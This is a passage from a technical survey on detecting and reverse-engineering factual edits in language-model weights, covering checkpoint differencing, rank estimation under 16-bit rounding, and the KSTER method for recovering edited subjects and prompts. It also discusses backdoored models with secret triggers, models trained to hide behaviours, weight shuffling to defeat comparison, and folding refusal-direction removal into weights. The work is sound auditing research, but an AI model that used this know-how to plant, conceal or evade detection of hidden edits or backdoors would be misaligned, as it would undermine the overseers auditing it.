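This single fact produces an update of rank two, and in a large matrix the rank could be far higher. The update would still have rank one if each weight's score were the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Real scores may come close to this, and the update would then have one large singular value and many small ones. On Llama 3, FisherEdit scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit on all three CounterFact measures, with the largest gain in specificity, from 73.3% to 75.7%.

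### RECT keeps only the largest relative changes

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that edits damage a model because they change its original weights too much, causing it to overfit to the edited facts. Their method, RECT, takes the update from another editor and scores each entry by its relative change:

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

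It keeps the entries with the highest scores, typically the top 40%, and sets the rest to zero. A modest change to a weight near zero can be kept even when a larger change to a large weight is removed.

Gu and colleagues measured 100 single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. On average, only 20% of entries changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 successive edits, 72.8% of entries had changed by more than that. Most entries in a ROME update are small rather than zero, so the updates they describe as "quite sparse" become truly sparse only when RECT deletes entries.

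As with thinned MEMIT updates, deleting entries usually raises the rank. Suppose the original matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), and an editor proposes the rank-one update on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The relative changes are 0.4 and 0.8 in the first row and 0.1 and 0.8 in the second. If RECT keeps the top three entries, it deletes the −0.2. The two rows are then no longer parallel, so the rank rises to two. The matrix is still close to rank one, because its new singular values are about 1.82 and 0.18.

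A rough calculation suggests the same is true at full size. Suppose RECT kept a random 40% of the entries in a ROME update to GPT-2 XL, and the entries were all about equally large. If the original singular value was s, the result would have one singular value of about 0.4s and many others no greater than about 0.02s. Its Frobenius norm would be about 1.6 times its spectral norm, whereas the two are equal for an intact ROME update. RECT doesn't choose entries at random, so the exact figures will differ. Still, an examiner who counted every nonzero singular value would badly overestimate the number of edits.

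The zeros in a RECT update also leave a trace. After one edit, about 60% of the entries in the edited matrix should match the base model exactly, and the changed entries should include unusually many whose original weights were small. This trace fades with repeated edits. If each edit changed an independent 40% of the entries, five edits would change about 92% of them.

Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of the original editors' efficacy and generalization and improved specificity. Keeping only 20% could hurt performance. RECT also did better than keeping a random 40%. However, Li and Chu found that they could randomly discard 80% of a MEMIT update without harm, so the importance of RECT's selection rule may depend on the editor and model. Edited models retained more of their ability to summarise text and answer questions, but sentiment analysis remained a problem.

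Gu and colleagues left larger numbers of edits to future work. Fang and colleagues later tested 2,000 edits on Llama 3. On CounterFact, RECT's efficacy was 66.1%, barely above MEMIT's, but its specificity was 61.4%, ten points higher than MEMIT's. On zsRE, RECT's efficacy was 86.1%, compared with 34.6% for MEMIT.

Fang and colleagues also added AlphaEdit's projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and report average gains of 28% in editing performance and 43% in general abilities. If RECT zeroes entries of the update after the projection, the update can affect common directions again. If the projection comes second, it fills in many of the zeros. Either way, a single matrix is unlikely to show both traces intact.

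## What the difference between two checkpoints shows

An examiner who has both the base model and the suspect checkpoint can subtract one from the other and look for these traces directly. The examination has six steps:

1. Check that the suspect checkpoint really descends from the base model.
2. Put the tensors (the stored arrays of weights) of both models in the same order, orientation and scale.
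3. Convert both to a high-precision number format, subtract, and list every tensor that changed, with the size of the change and the share of entries affected.
4. Compute the SVD of each difference.
5. Count the singular values that stand above the rounding noise.
6. Compare the changed tensors and their ranks with the footprints of known editors.

A change to one down-projection, with one singular value far above the rest, is consistent with ROME. Changes of similar rank to a few adjacent down-projections are consistent with MEMIT, PMET or AlphaEdit. Subtraction and SVD are routine, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the right base checkpoint, aligning the tensors and estimating the rank.

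### Finding the right base model

The obvious parent of a checkpoint can be the wrong one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared released models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base. Its real parent seems to be a checkpoint that the developers published on a separate branch, with which it had a similarity of 0.995. The singular values would not have exposed the mistake, because the difference from the wrong parent had singular values much like those of the difference from the right one.

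Ordinary instruction-tuned releases had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with their base models, while models specialised in mathematics or code had similarities of 0.20 to 0.60. A few edits should leave the cosine similarity very close to 1 in the edited matrices and exactly 1 everywhere else.

An adversary could also defeat the subtraction deliberately by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights*. For example, reordering the rows of the up-projection and the columns of the down-projection in the same way changes no output, but makes the two checkpoints look completely different. A difference that large would itself arouse suspicion. After a ROME or MEMIT edit, the examiner could even reverse the shuffle by matching the up-projection's rows to the base model's, because these editors don't change them.

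### What 16-bit storage does to the rank

Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format adds noise to the difference between two checkpoints. To estimate how much, suppose that the weights in the 4,096 × 14,336 down-projection of Llama 3 8B are all near 0.01. The figures for this example are calculated, not measured.

Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.000061, apart. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half that distance on either side, their standard deviation is τ = 0.000061/√12 ≈ 0.000018. The singular values of such a noise matrix lie roughly between

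$$\tau\,(\sqrt{14336}-\sqrt{4096}) \approx 0.001 \quad\text{and}\quad \tau\,(\sqrt{14336}+\sqrt{4096}) \approx 0.003$$

A rank-one update of strength 1 is about 300 times as strong as the strongest noise, but the stored difference still has 4,096 nonzero singular values, one near 1 and the rest between 0.001 and 0.003. A strength of 1 is realistic, since the norms that Li and Chu measured in Llama 2 imply that a single MEMIT edit had a strength of about 2, if it was orthogonal to the original matrix.

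A standard rank function working in double precision would therefore return 4,096 for a single edit. In single precision, the usual default cut-off would be about 0.0017, which is in the middle of the noise, so the function would return a smaller but equally meaningless number. Sun and colleagues recover edited subjects by first inferring the number of edits from the rank, so their method needs a sensible cut-off on a bfloat16 checkpoint.

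Altaf simulates the rounding errors and takes their largest singular value as the rounding floor. By Weyl's inequality, adding an error matrix E changes each singular value by at most the spectral norm of E, so rounding alone cannot produce a singular value above the floor. The floor is about 0.003 in the example, but it would be about 0.005 if both checkpoints had been rounded independently from more precise originals.

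A very weak update may be lost to rounding rather than hidden by noise. If an editor changes a stored weight by less than half the spacing, the weight rounds back to its old value. In an update of strength 1, a typical entry is about 0.00013, or two spacings. At strength 0.2, it is less than half a spacing, so rounding would erase most of the update. This matters little to the examiner, because rounding also removes most of the edit from the distributed model.

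Such losses are common in practice. In Altaf's first training runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. In the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, 39% and 52% of the entries in the stored differences were exactly zero. Unchanged entries are therefore weak evidence of RECT, which deletes the smallest relative changes. Rounding has much the same effect because representable values are closer together for smaller weights. The smallest surviving relative changes may help distinguish the two, since rounding erases those below roughly 0.2–0.4% and RECT's cut-off would probably be higher.

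Changing the number format can also look like a change to the whole model. Float16, another 16-bit format, keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16 for weights of this size, so converting from float16 to bfloat16 would alter about seven in eight weights. Every matrix would then differ from the original, but none of the differences would have a singular value above the floor.

### Measures of effective rank

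Researchers often summarise a spectrum by an effective rank, which estimates how many directions matter. Altaf compares five such measures. In the definitions, σᵢ is the i-th singular value, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ, and pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ².

The table lists the measures for the bfloat16 example, along with Altaf's averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, after instruction tuning. The last two columns are shares of the maximum rank.

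| Measure | Definition | One edit of strength 1, out of 4,096 (arithmetic) | Instruction tuning | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of the largest | 1 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| 90% energy rank | Number of strongest pieces that supply 90% of Σσᵢ² | 1 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | About 2,300 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1.04 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
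| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² divided by the largest σᵢ² | 1.02 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The entropy effective rank greatly overestimates the rank of the edit. It adds up the singular values without squaring them, and the 4,095 noise values sum to about 8, compared with 1 for the edit. The participation ratio and the stable rank square the values, which makes the noise negligible, so both stay close to 1.

The stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, the two norms compared in the earlier quick test for a single direction. It separates one edit from fine-tuning very well but is a poor way to count edits. If ten facts produced singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the stable rank would be only 1.55. Counting the singular values above the rounding floor would give the correct count, ten.

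Comparing the ranks of the two checkpoints can miss changes that computing their difference would reveal. Altaf added a random matrix to each attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled to match the size of the change from the developers' post-training. The entropy effective rank of the weights changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

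### Fine-tuning changes many matrices in many directions

Full fine-tuning can update every weight in a model. Altaf fine-tuned two models of up to 0.5 billion parameters in high precision, and at most about one attention or feed-forward weight in 100,000 stayed the same. After instruction tuning, the updates to the down-projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an average stable rank of about 125 out of a possible 896. Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated updates to this model, with an average stable rank of about 43 in the down-projections. A ROME update has a stable rank of almost exactly 1 and leaves the other matrices unchanged.

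Fine-tuning differences still have a few directions that are much stronger than chance would produce. Altaf found this in all thirteen released checkpoint pairs, the largest with 8 billion parameters. This pattern reveals little about what the model learned, since training on instructions, Wikipedia or Python code produced broadly similar spectra. A strong leading direction is therefore grounds for suspicion only if it is clearly stronger than those in comparable fine-tuned models.

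An edit may still stand out if someone also fine-tuned the model. Suppose fine-tuning changed the Llama matrix in our example as much, in relative terms, as post-training changed Qwen3-8B. Altaf found that post-training changed that model's weights by an average of 8.4% of their norm, and that the change had an average stable rank of 8.2% of the maximum. The example matrix has a norm of about 77, so the difference would have a Frobenius norm of about 6.4 and a spectral norm of about 0.35. An edit of strength 1 would be nearly three times as strong as the leading fine-tuning direction, but one of strength 0.3 would probably be hard to distinguish from the other fine-tuning directions. This comparison relies on averages, and some matrices will have stronger leading directions.

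### Merged adapters look more like edits

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns an update ΔW = BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the rank of ΔW can't exceed r. Developers often add the update to the weights and release the result as an ordinary checkpoint. The examiner then sees a difference of rank at most r in each changed matrix, usually in many layers and often in the attention matrices too.

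*HyperAdapt* (2025) measured the ranks of weight differences between checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA produced differences whose rank was close to zero as a share of the original matrices' rank. The paper's own adapter trains only n + m numbers for an n × m matrix but produced high-rank differences, so a high rank doesn't rule out an adapter.

The singular vectors of the finished matrix also differ between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds strong new singular vectors, called "intruder dimensions", that don't resemble those of the original matrix, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing ones. Intruder dimensions became less common once the adapter's rank was high enough. A strong edit could plausibly add one too, so finding one doesn't show which method was used.

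Location is usually the best clue, but it isn't conclusive. Someone could train a rank-16 adapter on just the five down-projections that MEMIT would edit. The difference would involve the same matrices as a MEMIT batch of 16 facts, with the same rank in each.

### Using singular vectors to audit a model

Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the strongest directions of a weight difference reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning. They took the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from the change in its down-projection. They ran ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its hidden states and each direction. Their method, WeightWatch, flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

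The main test of WeightWatch used models with backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase appears. WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of triggered responses on average in fully fine-tuned models, and nearly all of them in five models trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback. It caught every triggered response in four of five LoRA models, but only 67% in the fifth. It falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

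Zhong and Raghunathan blame the weak result on trigger words, such as "2024", that were common in the ordinary chats. But when they trained a similar model with rarer words, the rate rose only to 70%, and that model was also somewhat incoherent, which muddies the comparison. In an earlier version of the work, the fully fine-tuned models had the same problem, and detection averaged between 56% and 99% depending on the type of trigger. The main detection rates therefore depend partly on how cleanly the backdoor was planted.

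Subtracting the base model's weights mattered for detection. When the researchers took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection rates for the five reinforcement-learning models ranged from 7% to 100%, even with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

They also examined models trained to forget something. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of responses about hazardous biology and computer security from a model trained to forget those subjects. Removing the flagged directions from the second model's hidden states raised its accuracy on the biology questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before it was trained to forget. This required a looser setting that produced more false alarms. The same method failed on the Harry Potter model, which named the books correctly but attributed them to R.L. Stine.

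None of these models contained a ROME or MEMIT edit. WeightWatch might flag a question about an edited subject, because the edited matrix then produces an unusual output, but only when someone asks one. Zhong and Raghunathan also used a million chats to look for unknown behaviours in three popular models. They found directions linked to emoji and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, but the method likewise can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the chats. To find a single edited fact, it is more practical to compare the input directions of ΔW with a list of candidate subjects.

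An examiner can also add only the strongest piece of each difference to the base model and question the resulting model. This has worked on some models in AuditBench, a collection of 56 LoRA-trained models with hidden behaviours and further training to conceal them. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 85–98% of cases when the models had learned it from synthetic documents, but in only 18–38% when they had learned it from example conversations. In one adapter, most of the differences had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so a hidden behaviour unrelated to facts can leave nearly the same spectrum as one or two edits.

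### Why low rank does not prove a factual edit

Ordinary training can also produce a rank-one difference. Zhong and Raghunathan show that when gradient descent trains one matrix on a single fixed input v, every step adds a column vector times the same row vector, vᵀ, so the total change has rank one regardless of the number of steps. This result covers only plain gradient descent.

An examiner can use the row to distinguish this case from ROME. Gradient descent leaves the input itself as the row, whereas ROME leaves kᵀC⁻¹, where k is the subject's key and C is the key covariance. The examiner can compare the row with each candidate subject's key, both directly and after multiplying the row by C. The better match suggests which procedure produced the edit, if the candidates include the right subject.

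Removing a behaviour can also leave a rank-one difference. Suppose that a model's hidden states move along a direction u, of length 1, whenever it refuses a request. WeightWatch can remove that component from the hidden states while the model runs. A developer could instead build the removal into a matrix that writes to the hidden state:

$$W' = W - u\,(u^\top W), \qquad \Delta W = -u\,(u^\top W)$$

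Removing a direction u from the output of a weight matrix W changes W by a column times a row, as a ROME update does, although the change doesn't target a particular fact. For example, if W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and u is (1, 0), the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 2), so the difference has one nonzero row, (−2, −1).

A developer who wanted to remove the behaviour completely would probably change the attention output and down-projection matrices in many layers, using the same column u each time. MEMIT also pushes the hidden state in a similar direction at each edited layer, so a shared column is not conclusive evidence of a removal. A better test is to multiply uᵀ by the suspect matrix W′. After a removal, uᵀW′ is zero apart from rounding error, because the matrix can no longer produce output along u. A ROME edit generally leaves some output along its column.

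A factual change need not be low-rank either, since someone can teach a model a falsehood by full fine-tuning. To show that a low-rank difference is a factual edit, the examiner has to link its row space to a subject and find a question about that subject that the two models answer differently.

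## Recovering the edited subject and fact from the difference

Sun and colleagues presented their method for making this link, KSTER, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. KSTER recovers the subject first, then the relation, and finally the old object.

### The rows of ΔWC lie in the span of the edited keys

KSTER starts from the second form of MEMIT's update, which Sun and colleagues derive with the Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix after adding a low-rank term to it. The last factor in that form is C⁻¹, so multiplying the update by the key covariance C cancels it:

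$$\Delta W\,C = R\,(I + K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top$$

Here K holds the edited keys and R the changes they require.

Every row of ΔWC is therefore a weighted sum of the edited keys. The weights depend on R, which is unknown, so the examiner can't separate the individual keys. But the rows always lie in the span of the keys, and they span all of it if the keys are linearly independent and so are the columns of R.

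KSTER takes the SVD of ΔWC and keeps the N strongest input directions as the columns of a matrix V_N, where N is the rank of ΔW. It then scores the key k of each candidate subject:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\|V_N^\top k\|}{\|k\|}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between k and the span. It is 1 for a key inside the span and 0 for a key at right angles to it. KSTER returns the N candidates with the highest scores.

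The score doesn't depend on the strengths of the N directions, so a weak edit counts as much as a strong one if it can be distinguished from the noise. A constant factor in C doesn't matter either, because it rescales every row of ΔWC equally. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know how much weight the editor gave to old keys.

With 16-bit checkpoints, multiplying by C before computing the SVD could hide a weak edit, because rounding noise spreads over all directions and C amplifies it along the common ones. It is probably safer to discard the components of ΔW below the rounding floor first and then multiply what remains by C.

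### Inverting the worked example

ROME edits one fact, so the span is a single line and the score is the absolute cosine similarity between two vectors. In the earlier two-by-two example, the subject's key was (1, 1), C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the update was

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an examiner has this matrix and two candidates, the true subject with key (1, 1) and another with key (0, 1). Both rows of ΔW point along (0.25, 1). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true key and 0.97 with the other, so comparing the raw rows would pick the wrong subject. To limit the effect on ordinary text, the editor made its change mostly in the rare second direction, which tilted the rows towards (0, 1).

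Multiplying by C reverses the tilt:

$$\Delta W\,C = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&1.6\\-0.8&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows now point along (1, 1). The true subject scores 1 and the false one 0.71.

With a batch of edits, unlike a single edit, a combination of the edited keys can score as high as the keys themselves. If the edited keys are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the plane through them also contains their difference, (1, 0, −1), so a candidate with that key would score 1 although nobody edited it. A candidate whose key is (0, 0, 1), which lies outside the plane, still scores 0.82.

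Such accidents are much rarer in a real model. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 components, so a random key would score about √(100/14,336) ≈ 0.08 against the span of 100 edited keys and about 0.26 against the span of 1,000. Real keys resemble one another more than random vectors do, so unedited subjects will score higher than these figures. The gap between edited and unedited subjects should narrow as the number of edits grows.

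### One prompt is enough for every candidate

The examiner doesn't know which prompts the editor used, and the key depends on the words before the subject, though not on those after it, because these models attend only to earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues tested how much the preceding words matter in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using ten prompts for each of ten famous people. More than half of the attention went to the subject's own tokens, and each person's keys at the lowest edited layer were very similar across prompts.

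KSTER puts every candidate into the same sentence, "The mother tongue of {} is", even if the candidate is a company. Using any of four other templates, including one that began with the subject, changed recall by at most two percentage points in batches of 100. The calculation takes little compute because the examiner only has to run each name through the layers below the edited one and part of the edited layer itself.

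### The version for AlphaEdit

The rows of an AlphaEdit update already lie in the span of the projected keys, PK, so KSTER takes the SVD of ΔW directly. It projects each candidate's key in the same way before scoring it:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\|V_N^\top Pk\|}{\|Pk\|}$$

The part of a key that P removes cannot be recovered from the update. Sun and colleagues prove that two sets of keys that differ only in the removed directions produce the same update if R is the same. In the two-by-two example of AlphaEdit, P kept only the second component, and the update's rows pointed along (0, 1). P maps both the true key (1, 1) and the false key (0, 1) to (0, 1), so both candidates score 1 and cannot be distinguished using ΔW. At full size, the loss should be small because the default projection removes few directions.

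An examiner who doesn't know whether someone used MEMIT or AlphaEdit can run both versions. The version that matches the editor should leave a clearer gap between the N-th candidate and the next, although Sun and colleagues assume the editor is known and don't test this.

### How many subjects KSTER finds

The main experiments used GPT-J, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Sun and colleagues drew batches of 10, 50 or 100 facts from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE and used the subjects of all 2,000 as candidates. They repeated each test five times. Recall is the share of edited subjects among the N names that KSTER returned, so each missed subject also means that one returned name was wrong.

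For comparison, they built a baseline that uses only the models' outputs. It gives both models the mother-tongue prompt for each candidate and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-word distributions. It then returns the N candidates with the largest divergences. In the table, which covers batches of 100, the first figure is KSTER's recall and the second is the baseline's.

| Model | MEMIT, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE | AlphaEdit, zsRE |
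|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% / 88% | 96% / 86% | 99% / 92% | 99% / 96% |
| Llama 3 | 99% / 68% | 99% / 45% | 99% / 69% | 99% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% / 59% | 95% / 51% | 98% / 58% | 99% / 55% |

KSTER's recall was between 93% and 100% at every batch size. The baseline was nearly as good in some settings with batches of 10, but its recall ranged from 43% to 96% with batches of 100. Random guessing would achieve 5% recall at that size.

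Sun and colleagues think the baseline deteriorates because the output changes from many edits overlap. The choice of prompt may also contribute. There is no obvious reason for an edit to a company's headquarters to change what the model predicts after "The mother tongue of" and the company's name. Someone who could only query the two models would presumably try many prompts per subject, so the baseline probably understates what querying can achieve.

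Recall for ROME is 100% on all three models and both datasets, but each figure rests on five single edits. A method that worked 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in twenty attempts. The thirty successes together suggest a rate above roughly 90%, if the edits are independent. The baseline found 29 of the 30, so there is little evidence that an examiner needs the weights to find the subject of a single edit.

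Two thousand names is a short list for a real investigation, so Sun and colleagues added names from IMDb, the film database, to expand the pool to as many as 10 million. With batches of 100 MEMIT edits, recall fell by no more than three points and stayed between 93% and 97%, so only three to seven of the top 100 names were unedited. However, IMDb lists people, while many edited subjects are companies, places or products, whose keys may be easier to tell apart from a person's. Recall might be lower with a pool of 10 million companies.

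They also applied up to ten consecutive batches of 100 edits and examined the total difference. Recall remained between 94% and 100%. This fits the algebra, because the keys at the lowest edited layer don't change during editing. But if the pool stays at 2,000 names, the test gets easier as edits accumulate. After ten batches, picking 1,000 names at random would find about half of the subjects.

The examiner has to estimate C and may not have the editor's copy. On Llama 3, recall against MEMIT levelled off once the estimate used 100 text samples, compared with the standard 100,000, whether the samples came from Wikipedia, WikiText or the Pile. For AlphaEdit, ten samples were enough, perhaps because the projection removes so few directions that most keys change very little, even when the estimate is poor.

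### Finding the question through entropy

A recovered name doesn't show what the editor changed about it. Edits to the same subject share a row direction, so the second stage has to compare the models' behaviour. It uses the Shannon entropy of the next-word distribution, which is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\log P(t)$$

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Editors optimise the model to produce the new object with high confidence, so the entropy after the edited prompt should fall sharply. For each recovered subject, KSTER goes through a pool of candidate prompts and computes

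$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}} + 10^{-9}}$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Without it, the score is H_before/H_after − 1, so KSTER ranks the prompts by the ratio of the two entropies. This favours prompts that the edited model answers with near certainty. A prompt whose entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.1 scores 19, while one whose entropy falls from 6 bits to 2 scores only 2, even though its entropy fell further.

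The ratio misses edits when the base model already gave one answer a very high probability. If the base model gave French 99% and the edited model gives English 99%, the entropy barely changes and the score is close to zero, even though the answer is different. Comparing the two models' top answers would reveal the change. In most edits, the base model's top answer probably has a lower probability than that, so the entropy has room to fall.

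The pool held 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, zsRE and other sources, including the ones used in the edits. The next table shows the results for batches of 100 MEMIT edits. A "Top 20" result is a success if the right prompt, or the right old answer, is among the results for the twenty highest-ranked prompts.

| Dataset and model | Prompt, top 1 | Prompt, top 20 | Old answer, top 1 | Old answer, top 20 |
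|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 50% | 99% | 35% | 78% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 51% | 94% | 32% | 74% |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 47% | 97% | 33% | 81% |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 32% | 83% | 28% | 62% |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 33% | 76% | 7% | 42% |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 8% | 55% | 25% | 65% |

The method works much better on CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished statements, than on zsRE, whose prompts are questions. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complex syntax of questions. With AlphaEdit, top-20 prompt recall ranged from 87% to 100% on CounterFact and from 42% to 88% on zsRE across all batch sizes. With ROME, the right prompt was in the top 20 for all fifteen CounterFact edits (five per model).

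For MEMIT, they also report a semantic similarity of 0.78 to 0.88, measured with sentence embeddings, between the true prompt and the five highest-ranked ones. They take this as evidence that KSTER recovers the gist even when it misses the exact wording. The measure is hard to interpret without the similarity for randomly chosen prompts as a baseline. On zsRE, Qwen2.5 scored 0.78 although the right prompt was in the top five only 29% of the time.

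On CounterFact, adding 9,000 prompts written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to the pool lowered top-20 recall by only one or two points. The paper's text gives two points as the largest loss anywhere, but its zsRE results show Qwen2.5's recall falling from 63% to 52%. Part of that drop may be noise, since recall with the original pool was 55% in the main experiment.

At this stage, the base model mainly helps to rank the right prompt first. Sun and colleagues tried a simpler rule that uses only the edited model and picks the prompts with the lowest entropy. Its top-1 recall on CounterFact was 13 to 16 points lower than KSTER's, but its top-20 recall was at most three points lower. An examiner who already suspects that an edit concerns a particular person could therefore get a useful shortlist of questions without the base model.

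### Getting the old answer

Once the examiner has the subject and the prompt, the base model gives the old answer and the suspect model gives the new one. The last two columns of the table show results for the whole process, from the weight difference to the original output. Among the top twenty prompts, KSTER recovered 74–81% of the old answers on CounterFact and 42–65% on zsRE.

Recovering the exact prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the old answer. On zsRE, Qwen2.5 ranked the right prompt first in only 8% of cases, but its top-ranked prompt produced the right old answer in 25%, presumably because a prompt with different wording often asks for the same thing. The pattern was reversed for Llama 3, with 33% for prompts and 7% for answers, so even the correct question often failed to bring back the old answer. Sun and colleagues don't specify how they score a recovered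 answer, which makes this gap difficult to explain.

Twenty prompts per subject give up to twenty possible old answers, few enough for someone seeking a phone number to try them all. An auditor with 100 recovered subjects would have 2,000 questions, but should be able to shorten the list by asking both models every question and discarding those on which they agree. If the edit succeeded, the models must disagree on the edited question.

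### Two ways the prompt search fails

On Llama 3 and CounterFact, the true prompts that missed the top few places fell into two groups, the first ranking between 6th and 100th. For example, one edit concerned where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created. The true prompt, "{} was created in", ranked 17th, below prompts about other locations such as "The headquarters of {} is in" and "{} was developed in". Sun and colleagues conclude that the edited model treated the band as a generic thing with a location, so the edit made the model more confident about several related questions.

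This kind of failure may do little harm to an investigation. The base model probably also gives the same city for a band's place of origin and its "headquarters", so the wrong prompt would still produce the correct original answer. The failure also suggests that an examiner should read the top prompts together, since several location questions among them would indicate the type of fact that changed.

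In the second group, the true prompt ranked between about 700th and last. Entropy rose after the edit, which made the score negative and put the prompt near the bottom of the list. According to Sun and colleagues, the required change conflicted with the key statistics in C, so the edit raised the probability of the new object without making the model confident of it. Ranking the prompts by how far the two output distributions differ, as the baseline does for subjects, might catch some of these cases, because that measure doesn't depend on whether the model became more or less certain.

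### When the examiner knows less

Sun and colleagues prove that KSTER returns exactly the edited subjects if two conditions hold, along with some technical requirements on the matrices. The candidate pool must contain every edited subject, and the edited subjects' keys, computed from the generic prompt, must all lie closer to the span than any unedited candidate's key, by some minimum angle. Because the second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, the proof mainly establishes that the method reconstructs the right span. Recall was 93% in some tests, so real keys don't always meet that condition. Another theorem allows for errors in C that are small relative to the minimum angle.

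The first condition matters more in practice. KSTER always returns N names, whether or not the edited subject is on the list. The tests with 10 million names show that a long list isn't a problem, but they don't cover cases where the right name is missing. Public lists will tend to miss private individuals, the people a company would most often edit out of a model for privacy. Political misinformation is easier to search for because its subjects are usually well known.

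An examiner can guard against false matches by checking scores as well as rankings. To find out what score a true subject normally reaches, the examiner can edit the base model for a few known subjects, using the same editor and layer. If the best candidate from the suspect checkpoint scores well below that, the pool probably lacks the right name or the assumed editor is wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the editing method and its settings. An editor such as ENCORE, which shapes its rows with a different matrix from C, would need a different correction.

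In these experiments the edits were the only difference between the two checkpoints, so every strong direction corresponded to an edited subject. If the model had also been fine-tuned between checkpoints, V_N would contain other directions too, and the examiner would have to decide which directions to keep before scoring any names.

The results also depend on developers not trying to hide their edits. Sun and colleagues propose a privacy defence that makes the edited subjects harder to recover but somewhat weakens the model's general abilities.

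## Detecting an edited matrix without the original

An examiner who has only the suspect checkpoint can't split the edited matrix, W′, into the original and the update. The rank of W′ doesn't reveal the edit, because a trained down-projection normally has full rank both before and after an edit. In principle, training could have produced any matrix that an editor can produce, so the examiner needs to know what trained matrices usually look like and search for one that departs from the pattern.

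Thousands of edits often leave a few layers with unusually large norms. A single edit barely changes a matrix's norm, so to find it the examiner has to look for an unusual direction within the matrix.

### How strong an edit must be to stand out from noise

Random-matrix theory gives an exact answer for the simplest case, in which the original matrix is pure noise. Suppose that an m × n matrix has independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its singular values end near

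$$\sigma(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$$

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when someone adds a low-rank matrix whose directions are unrelated to the noise. They scale the entries to have variance 1/m, but the results are easier to apply when written in terms of σ. A rank-one update of strength s separates from the noise only if

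$$s > \sigma\,(mn)^{1/4}$$

Above this threshold, the largest singular value of the sum is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(s^2+\sigma^2m)(s^2+\sigma^2n)}{s^2}}$$

When the update is below the detection threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, and the corresponding singular vectors are essentially unrelated to the update.

For the 4,096 × 14,336 down-projection of Llama 3 8B and an illustrative σ of 0.01, the largest singular value of the noise is near 1.84 and the threshold is about 0.88. The table applies the formulas to updates of different strengths. Its last two columns give the cosine similarity between the update and the largest singular component on the output side (the columns) and the input side (the rows).

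| Strength of update | Largest singular value | Similarity, output side | Similarity, input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

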